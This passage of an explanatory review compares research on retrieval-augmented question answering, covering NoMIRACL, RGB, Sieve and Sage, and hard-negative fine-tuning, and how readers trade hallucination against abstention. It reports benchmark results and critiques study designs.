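Hallucination rates were lowest in Swahili and Yoruba. Thakur and colleagues suggest that the search returns passages that are easier to reject in these languages because their Wikipedias are small. Another explanation is that Llama-3-8B probably said "I don't know" to most questions in these languages, whatever the passages contained. Its hallucination rate was 4.0% in Swahili and 1.6% in Yoruba, but its error rate, the share of answers it missed when they were in the passages, was 80.8% and 91.7%. In Chinese the pattern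 was reversed, with a hallucination rate of 64.4% and an error rate of 6.0%.

Changes to the prompt had a similar effect on Mistral-7B.

| Prompt for Mistral-7B | Hallucination rate | Error rate | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.0% | 25.5% | 65.5 |
| Tells the model that it is an evaluator | 48.7% | 19.2% | 67.9 |
| Repeats the instruction at the end | 55.9% | 10.3% | 66.2 |
| Asks for an explanation before the answer | 30.3% | 33.8% | 64.1 |

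A model that ignored the passages and replied at random would have a sum of about 100. The wording moved each rate by up to 16 points but the sum by less than 4. The wording therefore affected how readily the model answered yes, but hardly affected how well it distinguished answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

NoMIRACL has no reference answers, but human annotators can judge passages without them. They can recognise a reworded answer or a second valid one that a string filter would miss, and can keep a passage as a negative if it mentions an Abel Prize winner from the wrong year. The work took 31 people about six months and still left errors. When reviewers relabelled a sample, they agreed with the annotators on just over 80% of question-passage pairs.

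Those errors matter most in the non-relevant subset, where a reader that finds an answer the annotator overlooked counts as hallucinating.

### Refusing to answer in RGB

A benchmark can also try to prevent models from answering from memory by asking about facts too new for them to have learned. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) did this with RGB, introduced in *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. ChatGPT wrote questions and answers from recent news articles, and the team checked them. For each question, they fetched ten web pages through Google, used a dense retriever to pick the 30 best-matching chunks, and sorted these by whether they contained the answer. RGB uses web text instead of Wikipedia, and it identifies negative passages with an automatic check instead of the human judgments used in NoMIRACL.

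In the "negative rejection" test, the reader model receives five documents that don't contain the answer and has to reply with a fixed sentence saying that the information is insufficient. Researchers counted exact matches, then had ChatGPT judge whether each reply was a refusal. Of the six models tested, ChatGPT itself refused most often according to its own judgments.

| Reader | English, exact sentence | English, judged | Chinese, exact sentence | Chinese, judged |
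|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 24.7% | 45.0% | 5.3% | 43.3% |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 10.3% | 41.3% | 6.3% | 36.3% |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 31.0% | 35.7% | 8.7% | 25.3% |

Even the best reader answered more than half of the questions it should have refused. The measures differ enough to change the ranking. By exact match in English, Qwen-7B-Chat looks better than ChatGPT.

A model that always refused would score 100% on this test, but RGB also has a test with the same instructions where some documents contain the answer. When one of the five documents contained the answer, ChatGPT answered 76.0% of the English questions correctly. It was therefore much better at finding an answer in the documents than at noticing when they didn't contain one.

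Chen and colleagues describe one error that is clearly a case of distraction. Asked which country won the most medals at the 2022 Winter Olympics, ChatGLM2-6B answered Germany, using a document about the 2018 Games. Another error is harder to judge. Asked who will direct the film *Irredeemable*, the same model named Adam McKay, because a document said that Fox had attached him to the project. The reference answer is Jeymes Samuel. The document may be older news, in which case the model's mistake was to trust an outdated source. Newer models have also probably read about the events of 2022 and 2023 in training, so these questions no longer reliably prevent them from answering from memory.

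### Removing the hard distractors

If hard negatives cause wrong answers, replacing them with less distracting passages should produce more abstentions. Trappolini and colleagues tested this on 1,000 questions from each of five datasets, four of them based on Wikipedia. They retrieved 25 passages per question, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet label the relevant ones, and gave the reader model five. Relevant passages always came first. The researchers filled the remaining places with either the irrelevant passages that the retriever ranked highest or those with the lowest distracting effect.

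For 87% of the questions, at least one of the 25 passages was relevant. A perfect reader would therefore have answered 87% correctly and abstained on 13%.

| Model | Irrelevant passages used | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Highest-ranked | 78.4% | 12.1% | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Least distracting | 80.2% | 16.7% | 3.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Highest-ranked | 72.1% | 18.5% | 9.4% |
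| Qwen-2.5-7B | Least distracting | 73.5% | 21.8% | 4.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Highest-ranked | 74.2% | 7.6% | 18.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Least distracting | 76.0% | 13.1% | 10.9% |

Across six models, wrong answers fell by between 40% and 68%. Correct answers rose by less than 2 points, so most of the eliminated wrong answers became abstentions. Trappolini and colleagues attribute the drop to questions with no relevant passage, where models can abstain more easily without hard distractors. This is plausible, but the published figures pool all questions and don't show the 13% separately.

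Two features of the design make the effect look clearer than it is. The team chose the weak passages by the reader model's tendency to abstain on each one, so the result mainly confirms that this tendency persists when the model sees five passages instead of one. The scoring also gives no credit for answers from memory when no passage is relevant, so some of the "wrong" answers that disappeared may have been true.

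### Sieve and Sage: abstaining for two reasons

A reader may also need to abstain when the answer is in the context but another document contradicts it. In *Sieve and Sage*, Won, An and Lee (2026) call a set of documents "unanswerable" if the evidence is missing and "distracted" if it contains both an answering document and a misleading one. They made the misleading documents by replacing the correct answer with a plausible wrong one, negating the statement, or applying it to a different subject. Their system should refuse both. In the earlier tests with a gold passage, a reader that refused distracted sets would have failed.

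The system has two parts. The Sieve, a classifier with 149 million parameters, reads the question and five documents and stops the process if it detects a misleading one. Otherwise the Sage, a fine-tuned language model with 8 billion parameters, answers or replies that the question is unanswerable. The table gives the share of document sets that received the right response from this system, from an unmodified model, and from a single model fine-tuned to do the whole task.

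| Test set | Source of documents | Unmodified model | Single fine-tuned model | Sieve and Sage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-google | Google search | 10.2% | 66.4% | 79.6% |
| MedQA | Medical abstracts | 32.2% | 48.9% | 68.2% |
| NQ-wiki | Wikipedia | 15.4% | 79.2% | 63.8% |
| WebQ | Wikipedia | 11.0% | 74.6% | 57.8% |
| RAG-Bench | Wikipedia | 12.5% | 39.7% | 36.8% |

The two-part system did better on search results and medical abstracts, but the single model did better on all three Wikipedia sets. The Sieve learned from only 814 examples, all with documents from Google searches, which may explain part of the difference.

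Won and colleagues also show why it helps to know the cause of a refusal. When the Sieve flagged a set as distracted, they removed each document in turn, checked the rest again and passed the cleaned set to the Sage. Accuracy on the flagged sets rose from 24.7% to 86.7% for NQ-google and from 38.0% to 94.3% for the RealtimeQA dataset. A system that only abstained would have missed those correct answers. For an unanswerable set, the better response is to search again.

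### Fine-tuning on hard negatives

Amiraz and colleagues tested whether training on hard negatives makes readers more reliable. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B on 800 questions from Natural Questions, each with five passages and the correct answer. They built three training sets from the same questions:

- "Retrieve" uses the top five passages from a dense retriever.
- "Rerank" uses the top five after a reranker has reordered the results.
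- "Hard" uses one relevant passage and the four most distracting ones for half of the questions, and the five most distracting ones, with nothing relevant, for the other half.

The most distracting passages came from the two searches and from text a language model wrote. The test questions came from the rest of Natural Questions and from PopQA, TriviaQA and WebQuestions. The test contexts mixed all three types of passage equally. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on questions with and without a relevant passage in the context.

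| Training set | Natural Questions: without / with | PopQA: without / with | TriviaQA: without / with | WebQuestions: without / with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8% / 56.7% | 8.7% / 61.3% | 39.8% / 86.4% | 19.0% / 53.8% |
| Retrieve | 21.0% / 62.4% | 16.6% / 73.2% | 56.8% / 87.1% | 28.4% / 59.9% |
| Rerank | 19.9% / 63.2% | 18.0% / 75.1% | 58.4% / 87.5% | 30.4% / 59.6% |
| Hard | 32.0% / 59.8% | 21.6% / 71.2% | 68.9% / 87.0% | 36.8% / 59.7% |

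Training on hard negatives gave the highest accuracy on all four datasets when the context held no relevant passage. When the context included one, accuracy was 3.4 points lower on Natural Questions and 3.9 points lower on PopQA than with the best of the other training sets, and almost the same on the other two datasets. Accuracy with a relevant passage was still higher than before fine-tuning on all four datasets.

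When no passage is relevant, the context doesn't contain the answer, so the gains must come from the model relying more on its memory. Hard training encourages this, since half of its examples pair five misleading passages with the correct answer. Part of the gain may also come from fewer refusals. An untrained model would score zero for replying that the documents did not mention the answer, and Amiraz and colleagues don't report how often that happened. Under the rule that gives credit for abstaining, these gains would all count as errors.

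### Does the training make readers robust?

The fine-tuned readers improved on three datasets they had not trained on, so they learned more than the answers to 800 questions. But their advantage depended on how the testers chose the passages. The next table shows Llama-3.1-8B's overall accuracy on Natural Questions for each kind of test context.

| Training set | Retrieve test | Rerank test | Hard test |
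|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% | 50.7% | 31.0% |
| Retrieve | 54.9% | 54.4% | 39.1% |
| Rerank | 53.6% | 55.9% | 39.1% |
| Hard | 51.8% | 50.8% | 47.6% |

Each training set did best on its own kind of test. Hard training added 16.6 points on the hard test but 0.1 on the reranked test, which is closer to real use. For the 8-billion-parameter model, hard training was not the best choice on the reranked test for any of the four datasets. The smaller model gained more widely, and did best with hard training on the reranked tests of TriviaQA and WebQuestions. The overall advantage of hard training therefore depends heavily on a third of the test contexts being hard.

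Reader models can also overfit to the number of passages they see in training. Won and colleagues trained their system on sets of five passages. On NQ-google, it gave the right response for 79.6% of sets of five, 66.3% of sets of three and 66.8% of sets of seven.

Training a reader to answer despite distractors can leave it unable to abstain. *Enhancing Noise Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Adaptive Adversarial Training* (2024) introduced RAG-Bench, whose samples always include a passage with the answer beside the misleading text, so a reader trained only on them gets no examples where it should refuse. Won and colleagues tested DTA-RAAT, a model whose training puts more emphasis on answering despite noise. On the answerable sets in their version of RAG-Bench, it answered 79.6% correctly, compared with 48.7% for an unmodified model. But it never abstained on any of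 the eight datasets, although 3,140 of the 4,052 RAG-Bench sets called for a refusal.

Training on both answerable and unanswerable questions doesn't guarantee a balance between missing answers and claiming ones that aren't there. Thakur and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on NoMIRACL's development questions, which include both kinds. Its error rate fell from 45.3% to 34.7%, but its hallucination rate rose from 26.8% to 44.7%. The tuned model claimed an answer for 83.0% of the unanswerable questions in Arabic. It claimed an answer for none of them in Telugu, but it missed 87.5% of the answers that were there. Mistral-7B got worse on both measures.

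*PRISMRAG* offers better evidence that training can carry over to other tasks. Kachuee and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-70B on 10,342 examples. About a quarter paired a gold passage with a copy in which a language model had changed names, places or dates, and the rest taught the model to plan its reasoning. The average score on 12 benchmarks, calculated as the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, rose from 78.4% to 83.8%. Scores fell from 93% to 89% on HotpotQA and from 83% to 71% on FinQA, which covers financial reports. The HotpotQA test had only 100 questions, so that drop may be due to chance. Because the training combined two methods, the average gain can't be credited to the altered passages alone.

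A stricter check is to train on one kind of misleading passage and test on another. The Sieve was trained only on documents with a swapped answer, yet it also detected negated statements and changed subjects. It had more trouble with a new field. On medical abstracts, it scored 50.0 out of 100 for detecting swapped answers, and 75.8 after training on a small number of medical examples. Training on astronomy examples raised the score to 80.0, which suggests that the Sieve had mostly lacked familiarity with the form of scientific abstracts rather than medical knowledge.
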